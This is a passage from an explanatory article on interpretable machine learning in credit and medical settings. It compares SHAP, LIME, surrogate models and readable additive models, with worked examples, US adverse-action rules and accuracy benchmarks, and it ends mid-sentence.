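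Gill and colleagues show that a lender can run the whole workflow with open-source software and lose little accuracy. Their study had no participants and no condition without explanations, so it could not show that the workflow helps anyone understand or decide better. As with Hall's credit card model, nobody can read the monotonic trees from input to output, so much of what the explanations revealed was new information about something close to a black box.

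Gill and colleagues warn that explanations can also make it easier for outsiders to copy a model or extract its training data, and that they can hide discrimination.

### General questions and individual ones

One argument for adding post-hoc explanations to an interpretable model is that people can use the two to answer different questions. For example, a regulator can use the model to see how income affects scores in general, and an applicant can use an explanation to see what counted most in her own case.

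The explainable neural network shows why the general answer may not be enough. On the mortgage data, seven of its ten small networks carried substantial weight. One depended almost entirely on income, but another combined the loan-to-value ratio with two facts about the loan's introductory rate. To find out how much her loan-to-value ratio counted, a borrower would have to calculate several weighted sums, look up each one on its curve, and then find a way to divide each curve's output among the features that went into it. SHAP supplies a rule for that division. But the team used a version of SHAP that only approximates the Shapley values for neural networks, so the borrower's answer could contain errors that the curves do not.

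This argument assumes that people can't get the individual answer by reading the model. That is false for the three-term loan formula, which gives the refused applicant her points for each feature. The harder it is to get an individual answer from a model, the more an explanation can add, but the weaker the claim that the model is readable. The argument works best for models in between, such as an additive model with 30 curves, where a person can inspect any one curve but would struggle to combine them in her head.

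### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

Another argument is that a refused applicant needs to know the specific reasons or a change she could make, and that a model's full formula doesn't pick these out for her. In the US, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the principal reasons, which lenders call adverse-action reasons. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that it is not enough to tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score or that the refusal followed from internal policy.

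The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that a lender's reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a principal factor, even if the applicant would find its relevance puzzling; the CFPB's example is the age of a car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

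The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average, taken either over applicants who only just passed or over all applicants. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

The refused applicant from the earlier example scored 46, four points below the pass mark. Her points appear below with two sets of invented averages.

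| | Income | Missed payments | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | +16 | −12 | −8 |
| Average for applicants who only just passed | +19 | −6 | −12 |
| Average for all applicants | +24 | −9 | −13 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, she lost 6 points on missed payments and 3 on income. Compared with all applicants, she lost 8 on income and 3 on missed payments. She gained points on debt in both comparisons. The lender can give both reasons either way, but the comparison group determines which comes first.

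The lender can't get the reasons from the formula alone, because someone has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. This supports the argument for adding a local explanation. But after making that choice, the lender can calculate the reasons by subtraction. For an additive model, comparing the applicant with all applicants gives the same numbers as SHAP with that baseline. The law therefore requires a local summary even of a readable model, but the lender doesn't need a separate procedure to approximate the model.

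A random forest doesn't assign points to each feature, so a lender that uses one does need something like SHAP. Hall gives the example of a credit card customer with a high predicted risk of default. He ranks her SHAP values and turns the top three into reasons: her most recent payment is two months late, her fourth most recent payment is two months late, and her third most recent payment was zero. These reasons are specific enough for her to check against her own records.

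A person who receives a notice explaining a decision can check that the facts in it are true, but not that they were the reasons for the decision. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce ones that are plausible but misleading. It compares these explanations to acceptance decisions that were attributed to virtues such as "leadership" but often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Combining an interpretable model with explanations has an advantage over explaining a black box here, because if the model is a formula, an auditor can recalculate the points and see whether the notice gave the right reasons.

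The argument also assumes that the explanation helps the applicant do something. A legally sufficient notice might read "income; missed payments", which would not tell her that an income of £40,000 would have been enough. A counterfactual explanation would tell her, but the rule doesn't require one. She also can't undo a missed payment, and can only wait until it is more than two years old, when the formula stops counting it.

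The CFPB also issued two circulars on this subject, 2022-03 on refusals based on complex algorithms and 2023-03 on the use of sample forms. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) notes that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents in the same notice and did not question their content. The official interpretation of the rule is not on the list, so the duty to give specific and accurate reasons remains.

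### When two accounts disagree

The remaining argument is that comparing two accounts of a model can reveal faults that one alone would not. If the accounts conflict, someone should investigate. Hall's simulation, in which LIME's formulas fitted some cases poorly, shows both the appeal and the difficulty of this idea.

In the simulated data, four features determined the outcome and eight were noise, and Hall switched about 15% of the outcomes at random. He used both LIME and SHAP to explain the same three predictions of his model, a boosted ensemble of trees. For a case with a high prediction, LIME attributed the largest contribution to one of the noise features, while SHAP attributed only a small contribution to it. Hall thinks LIME's linear formula may have picked up an accidental correlation among nearby cases that didn't reflect how the ensemble worked.

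For a case in the middle of the range, both methods gave a fairly large contribution to the same noise feature. Hall concludes that the ensemble itself was probably relying on noise there. A practitioner who investigated only disagreements between the methods would have found the fault in an explanation but missed the more important fault in the model.

Hall could recognise both faults because he had created the data and knew which features were noise, but a bank doesn't know this about its own data. The argument assumes that the two accounts make different mistakes and that someone can tell which account is wrong. Either assumption can be false. An additive model and a neural network trained on the same hospital records might both learn that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and comparing them would then not reveal the mistake.

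People learn less from a disagreement when one of the accounts is an interpretable model. If a SHAP chart conflicts with the loan formula, the formula still correctly describes how it computes its own scores. The chart may be faulty, the loan officer may have misread it, or the lender's software may be running something other than the formula on paper, which would be well worth discovering. But the conflict can't show that the formula predicts repayment poorly. To find that out, the lender needs a second model or new evidence about borrowers.

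### A black box with an interpretable companion

Paired models give the lender a second model beside the black box, either a surrogate or a comparison model. The two are easy to confuse because both might be a short formula or a small tree. But a surrogate only approximates the black box, while a comparison model is trained on actual outcomes, such as which borrowers repaid, and so gives the lender a separate prediction about the applicant.

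Suppose a lender uses a random forest, lends to anyone who scores at least 50, and has both kinds of companion. These are its scores for two applicants (again invented):

| | Random forest | Surrogate | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70 | 68 | 46 |
| Beth | 41 | 58 | 46 |

The surrogate closely matches the forest's score for Ann, but the comparison model gives her a failing score, so the loan officer has a reason to look at her application again. Beth gets a failing score from both the forest and the comparison model, but a passing score from the surrogate. The surrogate therefore fails to imitate the forest in her case, and the officer shouldn't use it to explain her refusal. Its passing score isn't evidence that Beth deserves a loan, because the surrogate wasn't trained on repayments.

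A small gap between a surrogate and a black box can also be misleading. The surrogate may reach similar scores from different features, which is Rudin's objection to the analysis of COMPAS. It may also fit well on average but make sizeable errors for individuals. Hall's three-level surrogate for the credit card model had a typical error of about 0.08 in the predicted probability of default. If a bank refused customers above a probability of 0.30, the surrogate could easily put someone the model scored at 0.26 above that cutoff.

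Surrogates are more useful for suggesting what a developer should examine next. In Hall's credit card model, the predicted risk rose sharply for most customers once their latest payment was two months late, but it didn't jump the same way for customers with the lowest and highest predicted risk. The surrogate tree provided a possible explanation. Its lowest predictions were for customers who were up to date and whose second most recent payment had been fairly large, which suggested that the two features interact. A developer can test that directly on the original model.

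When a black box and a simpler comparison model score an applicant differently, the black box may have captured a real interaction that the simpler model can't express, or it may have fit noise. The data may also have included too few similar applicants for either score to be reliable. The size of the difference doesn't show which of these is true, or why the black box gave its score.

For yes-or-no predictions, it is possible to work out how useful disagreement is as an alarm. If two models disagree, exactly one of them is right. It follows that:

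share of disagreements in which the black box is right = ½ × (1 + (comparison model's error rate − black box's error rate) ÷ disagreement rate)

Suppose a lender tests both models on 1,000 past borrowers. The forest misclassifies 150 of them, the comparison model misclassifies 170, and the two disagree on 100. The forest is therefore right in 60 of the disagreements and wrong in 40. Its error rate is 40% where the models disagree and about 12% where they agree, so disagreement does identify riskier cases. But it catches only 40 of the forest's 150 mistakes, because both models make the other 110.

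The value of a comparison model also depends on what the lender's officer does when the two models disagree. If she always sides with the comparison model, she is in effect using it for every applicant, and the number of mistakes rises from 150 to 170. Reviewing the 100 disagreements improves on the forest only if she reverses more of its 40 wrong predictions than of its 60 right ones. To do that, she probably needs information that neither model used, such as a letter from the applicant's employer.

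A comparison is easier to use during development, when thousands of cases have known outcomes and nobody is waiting for a decision. Gill and colleagues made one at this stage with the roles reversed, training unconstrained models as a check on the constrained ones. They found a small difference and kept the constrained models.

US lending rules also limit what a companion model can do. The reasons for a refusal must describe factors that the lender scored, so a lender that decides with a forest can't take its reasons from a comparison model that played no part in the decision. Reasons from a surrogate would be acceptable only if they matched the factors that lowered the forest's score for that applicant, and a good average fit doesn't show that they do. The CFPB says that if an applicant's score falls in a grey band and a person then reviews and refuses her application, the reasons must come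 from both the score and the review. A lender that sends applications to a loan officer when its models disagree might well have to do the same.

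## Whether a local explanation adds anything to a model that can already be read

Hall adds SHAP charts to models that people can read, while Rudin and her colleagues think such models don't need them. For simple models, arithmetic can settle part of this dispute, because anyone can calculate the SHAP values exactly and compare them with the model's formula.

### SHAP for a linear formula

Take a model with two features:

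f = 10 + 3a − 2b

Suppose that a averages 2 and b averages 1 in the reference population, the group the developer compares each person with. The average prediction is 10 + 6 − 2 = 14, which SHAP uses as its baseline. For a person with a = 4 and b = 3, the model predicts 10 + 12 − 6 = 16. SHAP divides the difference of 2 between the two features.

SHAP reveals a person's features one at a time and records how the expected prediction changes. For any feature not yet revealed, it averages over that feature's values in the reference population.

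| Features revealed | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| a only | 10 + 12 − 2 = 20 |
| b only | 10 + 6 − 6 = 10 |
| Both | 16 |

A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all possible orders of the features. If a comes first, the expected prediction rises from 14 to 20, and b then lowers it to 16. If b comes first, it falls from 14 to 10, and a then raises it to 16. Both orders give +6 for a and −4 for b, so these are the Shapley values, and 14 + 6 − 4 = 16.

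The orders agree because the effect of a in a linear formula doesn't depend on b. Each attribution is simply the feature's weight multiplied by the person's distance from the average:

attribution of feature i = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Someone who has the formula already knows the weights and can look up the person's values, so the chart adds information only about the reference population, not about the model. For example, an attribution of +6 and a weight of 3 imply that this person's a is 2 above average. Since this person's a is 4, the average must be 2.

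The attribution still depends on the choice of population. If the developer had used a group in which a averages 5, the attribution of a would have been 3 × (4 − 5) = −3 instead of +6 for the same model and person. US lenders make this choice when they select the reasons they give for refusing credit.

Someone without the formula can learn much more from the same chart. If she knows the averages and that the model is linear, she can recover the whole model from this one explanation by dividing 6 by 2 and −4 by 2 to get the weights, then using the baseline to get the constant.

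### Additive models with curves

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extend this result from straight lines to curves. If a model is a sum of one function gᵢ per feature, SHAP recovers those functions:

attribution of feature i = gᵢ(xᵢ) − average of gᵢ

A developer who computes an additive model's SHAP values for thousands of patients and plots the attribution of age against age will get the age curve that the model already contains, shifted up or down by a constant.

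The result holds for interventional SHAP, the version that most software approximates, even if the features are correlated. Interventional SHAP fills in an unrevealed feature from the whole population, whatever the revealed values are. Observational SHAP uses only people who share the revealed values, so it can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose the model is f = 3a, a averages 2, and b always equals a but does not appear in the formula. For a person with a = 4, interventional SHAP gives +6 to a and nothing to b. Observational SHAP gives +3 to each, because revealing that b is 4 also reveals that a is 4. A reader who has the formula can see at once that the credit for b reflects a correlation in the data, which the SHAP chart alone doesn't show.

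Bordt and von Luxburg also point out that, contrary to a common belief, SHAP doesn't describe how the model behaves near the person. If an applicant's income lies on a flat stretch of the income curve, far below the curve's average height, it gets a large negative attribution even though a small pay rise wouldn't change her score. She could see both facts on the curve, but the attribution gives her only the first.

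"From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back" describes its result as a partial reconciliation between post-hoc explanations and interpretable models. It shows that SHAP explains additive models exactly, so a SHAP chart of an additive model only repeats, for one person, what the model's curves already show.

### Where attributions lose information

The formula can also contain information that the chart lacks. Keep the same averages and the same person, assume that a and b are independent, and compare two models:

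f = ab

g = 2a + 3b − 5

| Features revealed | Expected prediction of f | Expected prediction of g |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| a only | 4 | 6 |
| b only | 6 | 8 |
| Both | 12 | 12 |

In f, revealing a adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, which averages 4. Revealing b adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, which averages 6. In g, a always adds 4 and b always adds 6. The two SHAP charts are therefore identical, with a baseline of 2, attributions of +4 for a and +6 for b, and a prediction of 12.

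The models differ almost everywhere else. If a rises from 4 to 5, f rises by 3 and g by 2. If b falls to 0, f predicts 0 and g predicts 3. A person who wants to know what would happen if her circumstances changed needs to know which model is being used, and she can learn that from the formulas but not from the charts.

The information disappears because SHAP divides interactions among single features. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, write a model as an average, plus a main effect for each feature, plus interactions. A feature's Shapley value is then its main effect plus half of each pairwise interaction it belongs to, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. For f this gives:

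ab = 2 + (a − 2) + 2(b − 1) + (a − 2)(b − 1)

For the person above, the terms are 2 + 2 + 4 + 4. The last term is the interaction, and SHAP splits those 4 points equally between the two interacting features.

A longer explanation can keep the interaction separate. Bordt and von Luxburg propose *n*-Shapley values, which include terms for groups of up to *n* features. With *n* = 2, the chart for f would show +2 for a, +4 for b and +4 for the pair, while the chart for g would show +4, +6 and 0. The values recover a model fully only if *n* is at least the size of the largest group of features that interact in it. Bordt and von Luxburg found interactions among very large groups of features in a random forest that predicted income, so a complete explanation of that forest would be long. A readable model has few interactions, which makes the longer explanation practical, but a person can usually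 see those interactions in the model itself.

A cardiovascular study shows why a developer may need the separate terms. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained several models to identify which of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey had had a heart attack. One was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model that also includes some pairwise interactions. With the same cut-off for both sexes, it identified 89.0% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women.

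The team could see in the model's terms that sex interacted with age, general health and smoking. They deleted every term that involved sex, which reduced the gap in detection rates from 0.128 to 0.043, averaged over five runs. When they also gave each sex its own constant, the gap fell to 0.010. A developer could not have made these edits from a SHAP chart, which would have split the interaction between sex and age equally between the two. But the team closed the gap about as well by using different cut-offs for men and women, which also worked on a black box.

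When a readable model contains interactions, an explanation procedure can make it easier to read. The same model can be written in several ways. Someone who sees f written as ab might think it contains only an interaction, but the longer version above shows that each feature also has its own effect. Yang and colleagues use purification, which moves averages out of the interactions and into the main effects until only one version is left.

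They apply this to boosted ensembles of shallow trees. Nobody could follow hundreds of trees, but if each is at most two levels deep, the ensemble equals a sum of curves and two-feature heat maps. The conversion happens after training, like a post-hoc explanation, but it is exact. The result is readable only if it has few terms. An ensemble with 37 features, for example, could have 37 main effects and 666 pairwise interactions.

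### When an explanation narrows down the model

How much a person learns from an explanation depends on what she already knew. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* formalizes this idea by starting with all the models she considers possible, such as every decision tree with at most three levels. After she sees a prediction, she can discard the models that would have predicted something else. After she sees the explanation, she can also discard the models for which it would be wrong. The explanation is informative if the remaining models form a less complex set than those left after the prediction alone.

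The paper measures complexity with Rademacher complexity, which is how well the models in a set can match random labels. Draw n cases, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and choose the model from the set that matches those labels best. The complexity is the average quality of the best match:

Rₙ(F) = average of [ max over f in F of (1/n) × (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) ]

F is the set of models, the x's are the cases and the σ's are the random labels. Suppose every model's output lies between −1 and +1. A set that contains only one model has a complexity of 0, because a fixed model agrees with random labels as often as it disagrees. A set that can match any labels perfectly has a complexity of 1. For an example in between, take two cases and a set of two models, one that always answers +1 and one that always answers −1. If the two labels are the same, one of the models matches both, for a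 score of 1. If they differ, each model gets one right and one wrong, for a score of 0. These outcomes are equally likely, so the complexity is ½.

An explanation can rule out some models without being useful, so the simpler test of whether it rules out any model is too easy to pass. A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Someone who learns that the slope is zero at her case can rule out only the trees that split exactly there. The remaining trees can match random labels as well as the full set could, so she has learned nothing useful.

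Whether a SHAP explanation adds anything to a decision tree depends on how deep the tree can be. If it can have any depth, the explanation is never informative. A person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average prediction and its predictions for inputs that share at least one feature value with that person. A deep enough tree can put other people in leaves so small that they contain none of those inputs and hardly affect the average. Two trees can therefore give one person the same SHAP values but make completely different predictions for a thousand others.

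A SHAP explanation is informative for trees with at most K levels, provided n is large enough. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so they reveal the average. A tree with K levels has at most 2ᴷ leaves. If matching the random labels takes all of them, no leaf is left to bring the tree's average to the value the explanation reveals. Trees that agree with the explanation therefore cannot match some labels that the trees could match before it was given.

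The same contrast holds for anchors, which explain decisions with a rule, such as "the lender refuses applicants with at least two missed payments". An anchor's precision is the share of the applicants it covers for whom it gives the right answer. If the precision is 95% and the trees can have any depth, the anchor isn't informative, because the exceptions could be anywhere, including at the applicant the reader cares about. The anchor is informative for shallow trees, which have too few leaves to scatter the exceptions so freely. An anchor with no exceptions is informative at any depth, as long as it covers some share of the population, because it gives the right answer for every applicant in a region.

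One of the theorems shows that a SHAP explanation isn't informative about an additive model if the model's curves can be arbitrarily jagged, even though SHAP recovers the height of each curve exactly. A reader can't infer the height of the income curve at £33,000 from its height at £32,000 unless they know that the curve is fairly smooth. Someone who can see the plotted curve doesn't have to assume that it is smooth.

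These theorems give only yes-or-no answers, so they don't measure how much a reader learns. The paper also acknowledges that it can't determine how simple a set of models must be before explanations become useful in practice. "Trees of any depth" is an extreme case. A bank's customer might reasonably assume that the bank's model isn't wildly irregular, but she can't check this from the explanation.

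The definition also covers a reader who has the full formula, although this is an inference from the definition, not a theorem in the paper. The set of models she considers possible contains the same single model before and after the explanation. Its complexity is 0 both times, so no explanation, however faithful, can be informative about the model. She may still learn about the reference population from an explanation, as she can from SHAP for the linear formula.

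A local explanation can save the reader work even when she can read the model itself, because she may not have worked out everything the model implies. Someone looking at a decision tree with 200 leaves, for example, hasn't done that and may never do it.

### The work an explanation can save

A local explanation of a short formula saves little effort, because someone like the refused loan applicant can work out the answer in her head. Explanations are more useful for decision trees, because a person can follow a tree correctly and still misunderstand the reason for a decision.

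Suppose a lender uses a tree that first separates customers of at least five years from newer ones. In both branches, the lender refuses anyone who has missed two or more payments. It approves all other long-standing customers, but approves other newer customers only if their debt is at most 40% of their income. The tree has five paths, and the right-hand column lists the conditions that are enough to determine the decision for each.

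| Path | Decision | Enough to fix the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Long-standing customer, two or more missed payments | Refuse | Two or more missed payments |
| Long-standing customer, fewer than two missed payments | Approve | Both conditions |
| Newer customer, two or more missed payments | Refuse | Two or more missed payments |
| Newer customer, fewer than two missed payments, debt above 40% | Refuse | Newer customer, debt above 40% |
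| Newer customer, fewer than two missed payments, debt 40% or less | Approve | Fewer than two missed payments, debt 40% or less |

If a long-standing customer with two missed payments reads her path, she will find both facts on it. She might think her time with the lender contributed to the refusal, but the missed payments alone were enough. Four of the five paths contain a condition that made no difference.

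Rearranging the tree can't remove the problem. The table shows that applicants with fewer than two missed payments are approved if they are long-standing customers or have low debt. Some applicants meet both of these conditions, but each applicant can follow only one path through a tree, so any tree for this lending rule must attach an unnecessary condition to at least one approval.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that only a very restricted class of functions can be written as a decision tree without unnecessary conditions. They also prove that for some functions, every tree has paths on which the unnecessary conditions outnumber the necessary ones by an arbitrarily large margin. They found unnecessary conditions throughout trees from several learning algorithms and in a wide range of published trees. They conclude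 that people shouldn't regard decision trees as interpretable if being interpretable means having short explanations.

That conclusion depends on a narrow definition. The lender's tree is readable as a description of its lending rule, and the problem arises only when someone treats a path as the reason for one decision. A program can fix this by dropping a condition from the path, checking whether any leaf that is still possible gives a different answer, and leaving the condition out if none does. Izza and colleagues give algorithms that remove all such conditions in negligible time. The shortened reason is a true statement about the tree, so it avoids Rudin's objection that explanations approximate the model. It is the clearest example of a post-hoc explanation that improves on reading the model.

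SHAP gives different information. Suppose that every split divides applicants in half, that the three features are independent, and that an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. Consider a long-standing customer who was refused, with two missed payments and debts above 40% of her income. From a baseline of 0.375, SHAP assigns −0.417 to her missed payments, +0.083 to her time as a customer and −0.042 to her debt. The last two values are not zero, even though changing either or both of those features would not alter the decision while she has two missed payments.

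The chart's arithmetic is correct. SHAP compares her with the average applicant, and among applicants in general, long-standing customers are more likely to get a loan. But the chart will still mislead a reader who wants to know what mattered in her own case. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, find a similar weakness in both Shapley values and LIME. Neither method can reliably identify the features that matter locally, even if the calculation is exact and the features are independent, so more computing power won't solve the problem.

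Other questions about a readable model can take much more work. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) analyses local explanations that identify which features were sufficient for a decision or which minimal changes would reverse it. Most of the problems it considers are NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every instance quickly. They can become manageable if the explanation is short or the model is small in certain respects. The fast algorithms for trees don't contradict this, because they find a list of conditions from which nothing can be removed, which isn't necessarily the shortest list that would do. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so small models may still be easy to explain. But it does show that someone can have the whole model and still need a lot of computation to answer a question about it.

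A counterfactual saves some of this work, but it leaves out how far the advice extends. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a card that states this in plain language. The researchers made an example card for a decision tree they had trained on German credit data. The tree refuses a loan to an applicant without savings, and the counterfactual advice is to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks.

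According to the card, the advice also holds for larger savings, but only as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The card also shows that similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings, would get the same advice. An applicant given only the counterfactual would have no reason to suspect that opening a checking account could lead to her being refused the loan.

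Everything on the card follows from the tree, so the card adds nothing for someone who has checked all the relevant leaves, but few applicants would do that. With the three-term loan formula, the same checks take seconds. Any income above the £40,000 that the refused applicant needed would also be enough, and if her debt rose by five percentage points she would need £4,000 more. A card is therefore more useful for a tree than for a short formula. It is more useful still for a random forest, where Günther and colleagues show that going further in the recommended direction can turn an approval back into a refusal. Experiments would have to test whether people make better use of such explanations than of the model itself.

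### Errors in explanations of a readable model

An explanation saves work only if it is accurate enough to rely on. Removing conditions from a tree path is exact, but LIME and some versions of SHAP estimate their results from samples. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured how much this matters by running LIME and SHAP on their explainable boosting machine. They could check the estimates against each feature's importance, which can be read directly from the model.

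They compared the rankings of features with Kendall's tau, which is the share of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For example, four features make six pairs. If an explainer swaps the top two features and gets the rest right, five pairs are in the same order and one is in the opposite order, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − tau) ÷ 2, which gives the last column below.

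| Method and the model it explained | Samples | Tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, boosting machine | 25 | 0.724 | 14% |
| KernelSHAP, boosting machine | 500 | 0.870 | 7% |
| LIME, boosting machine | any number | about 0.63 | 19% |
| TreeSHAP, a black-box tree ensemble | 10,000 | 0.884 | 6% |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for any model, and TreeSHAP calculates them for trees. The last row compares the importances from one model with those from another, so the errors in that row may come from the models as well as the method.

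The team also compared the ten features that LIME ranked highest with the true top ten. The overlap was 0.45 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They say LIME got roughly half of the strongest features wrong, which slightly overstates the error. Two lists of ten that share six features have an index of 6 ÷ 14 = 0.43, so LIME got about four of the ten wrong.

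KernelSHAP's ranking improved as the number of samples grew, so at least part of its error was sampling error. It is unclear what counted as a sample, but TreeSHAP doesn't need to sample combinations of features, so its 10,000 samples were presumably respondents. If the same is true for KernelSHAP, the first row describes an average over only 25 people. A condition that affects 4% of the population would be missing from a group that size 36% of the time, and even a perfect explainer would then give the wrong importance for it.

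If SHAP and the boosting machine define importance differently, more samples can't remove the resulting difference. Bin Tareaf and colleagues call the machine's own importances exact but do not give the formula for them. The model contains pairwise interactions, which its importances might list separately, while SHAP divides them between the two features. Researchers also combine individual contributions into an overall importance in different ways. Yang and colleagues use the variance of a feature's contributions, while others average their absolute size.

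Ranking features by the average size of their contributions can give a different order from ranking them by variance. Suppose that feature P adds 2 points for half of all patients and subtracts 2 for the rest, while feature Q adds 9 points for one patient in ten and subtracts 1 for everyone else. P ranks first by average size (2 versus 1.8), but Q ranks first by variance (9 versus 4). A method could therefore calculate every contribution correctly and still get a tau below 1.

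LIME may also never have improved because it defines a feature's importance differently from SHAP. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that LIME and KernelSHAP both approximate the model with a simpler function but use different neighbourhoods around the case, so they estimate different quantities and can both be right when their rankings differ. For example, in the formula f = 10 + 3a − 2b, a version of LIME that reports the effect per unit would give weights of 3 and −2 for every case and rank a first. If people typically differ from the average by 0.1 on a and by 5 on b, their absolute SHAP values would average about 0.3 for a and 10 for b, and b would rank first.

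The team also put LIME at a disadvantage by coding categories, such as the respondent's state and ethnicity, as whole numbers. A straight line through numbered states has no sensible meaning, so LIME might have done better with a different coding. The results don't show how much of its error came from the coding and how much from the definition.

If a model has only one curve per feature, the developer can avoid this error entirely, because she can calculate the SHAP values exactly by subtraction. If it also has a few pairwise interactions, she can use Yang and colleagues' method, which splits each interaction equally between its two features. The audit's figures also describe rankings over many respondents. Averaging cancels some of the errors in individual explanations, so a chart for one patient could well be less accurate than those figures suggest.

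## Whether combining models costs or gains accuracy

If a lender's readable model already predicts as well as any black box, combining the two can't improve its predictions much. The possible gain depends on how much less accurate readable models are than black boxes, which researchers have measured on many tabular datasets.

### How far readable models fall behind

In the detailed results of a study by Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and colleagues, the best black box beat the best readable model on 69% of 90 datasets. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* summarises the study but claims that a company could use a readable model without sacrificing accuracy on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets. The article doesn't explain the discrepancy. Its writers may have reversed the figure, or they may have ignored small differences, which would be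 defensible because the gap was small on most datasets and very large on only a few.

The study's design also favoured black boxes. The team limited readable models to seven elements, such as rules or coefficients, and didn't test additive models with curves. They also used the same test data to choose the best model of each type and to compare the winners. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, and the team chose from up to six kinds of black box but only three kinds of readable model.

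The gap is much smaller in comparisons that include additive models. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the explainable boosting machine (EBM) had an average AUC of 0.9080 on 24 real-world datasets, against 0.9094 for LightGBM, a black-box tree ensemble. On 16 synthetic datasets the EBM scored higher, at 0.9350 to LightGBM's 0.9301. In the heart-attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, the EBM scored 0.8430 and the best black box 0.8440, a difference well within the 0.005 margin they had set in advance. That black box took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, while the EBM took a tenth of a second.

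These additive models can contain dozens of curves and heat maps, so they are much harder to read than a seven-line rule list. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* proposes two more compact models, which trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points on average. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks is therefore about how long a model can be and still count as readable.

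The gap also varies between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using macro F1, a measure that gives every outcome equal weight and equals 1 for perfect predictions. The better of logistic regression and a decision tree trailed the best black box by 0.015 to 0.042 on five datasets, and by 0.098 and 0.190 on the other two. A developer who tried only logistic regression would have greatly overestimated the gap on one dataset, where logistic regression scored 0.358, the tree scored 0.932, and XGBoost, another black-box tree ensemble, scored 0.974.

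Developers can't easily tell in advance which readable model to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, usually did best. For predicting categories, no method ranking was stable, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably show which method would do best. Billa and colleagues didn't test black boxes, but they describe *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on additive models, as strong evidence against a general trade-off.

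The accuracy comparison also depends on which black box is used. *TabArena* (2025) gives a tuned ensemble of RealMLP, a neural network, an Elo rating of 1569 and a tuned XGBoost model 1409. On the usual Elo scale, that 160-point difference means RealMLP would win about 72% of their head-to-head comparisons. A readable model that matches XGBoost may still lose to the best black box, although Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much.

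On a typical tabular dataset, a developer willing to use a large additive model can gain little accuracy by combining it with another model. Combining models can help more on the minority of datasets with a large accuracy gap, or when people need a model short enough to read in a minute.

### Using a black box to train a readable model

Post-hoc explanations can't close any of this gap because they don't change a model's predictions, though a loan officer may decide differently after reading them. Likewise, a paired model is only as accurate as its black box when the black box makes the decisions.

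But the developer can instead discard the black box and let the surrogate make the decisions. The surrogate could predict better than a readable model trained directly on the outcomes. Suppose nine of ten similar borrowers repaid their loans and the tenth defaulted after an accident. A small tree trained on the outcomes might waste one of its few branches on the tenth borrower. If the black box predicts that all ten will repay, a tree trained on its predictions has no exception to fit.

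On the 90 datasets Goethals and her colleagues used, surrogates, which are readable models trained on a black box's predictions, did slightly better on average than readable models trained on the outcomes. The gain came from datasets on which a black box had outperformed the readable models. Where a readable model had already done at least as well as the black boxes, training on a black box's predictions made no significant difference.

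*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses the black box only to identify which features interact. The black box is a foundation model, here a large model pre-trained for tabular prediction, and the developer adds only the interactions it identifies to an additive model. With four interactions chosen this way, a boosting machine ranked above XGBoost on a collection of regression datasets. The method narrowed the gap between readable models and black boxes in general but didn't eliminate it.

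Both methods combine the approaches during training and produce one readable model, so every applicant can trace the decision she receives. Rudin accepts this use of black boxes. If training this way recovers enough accuracy, the developer doesn't need a more complicated arrangement.

### When dividing the cases pays off

In a routed model, the readable model h_s handles the inputs inside the region Ω and the black box h_c handles the rest. If C is the transparency share, then:

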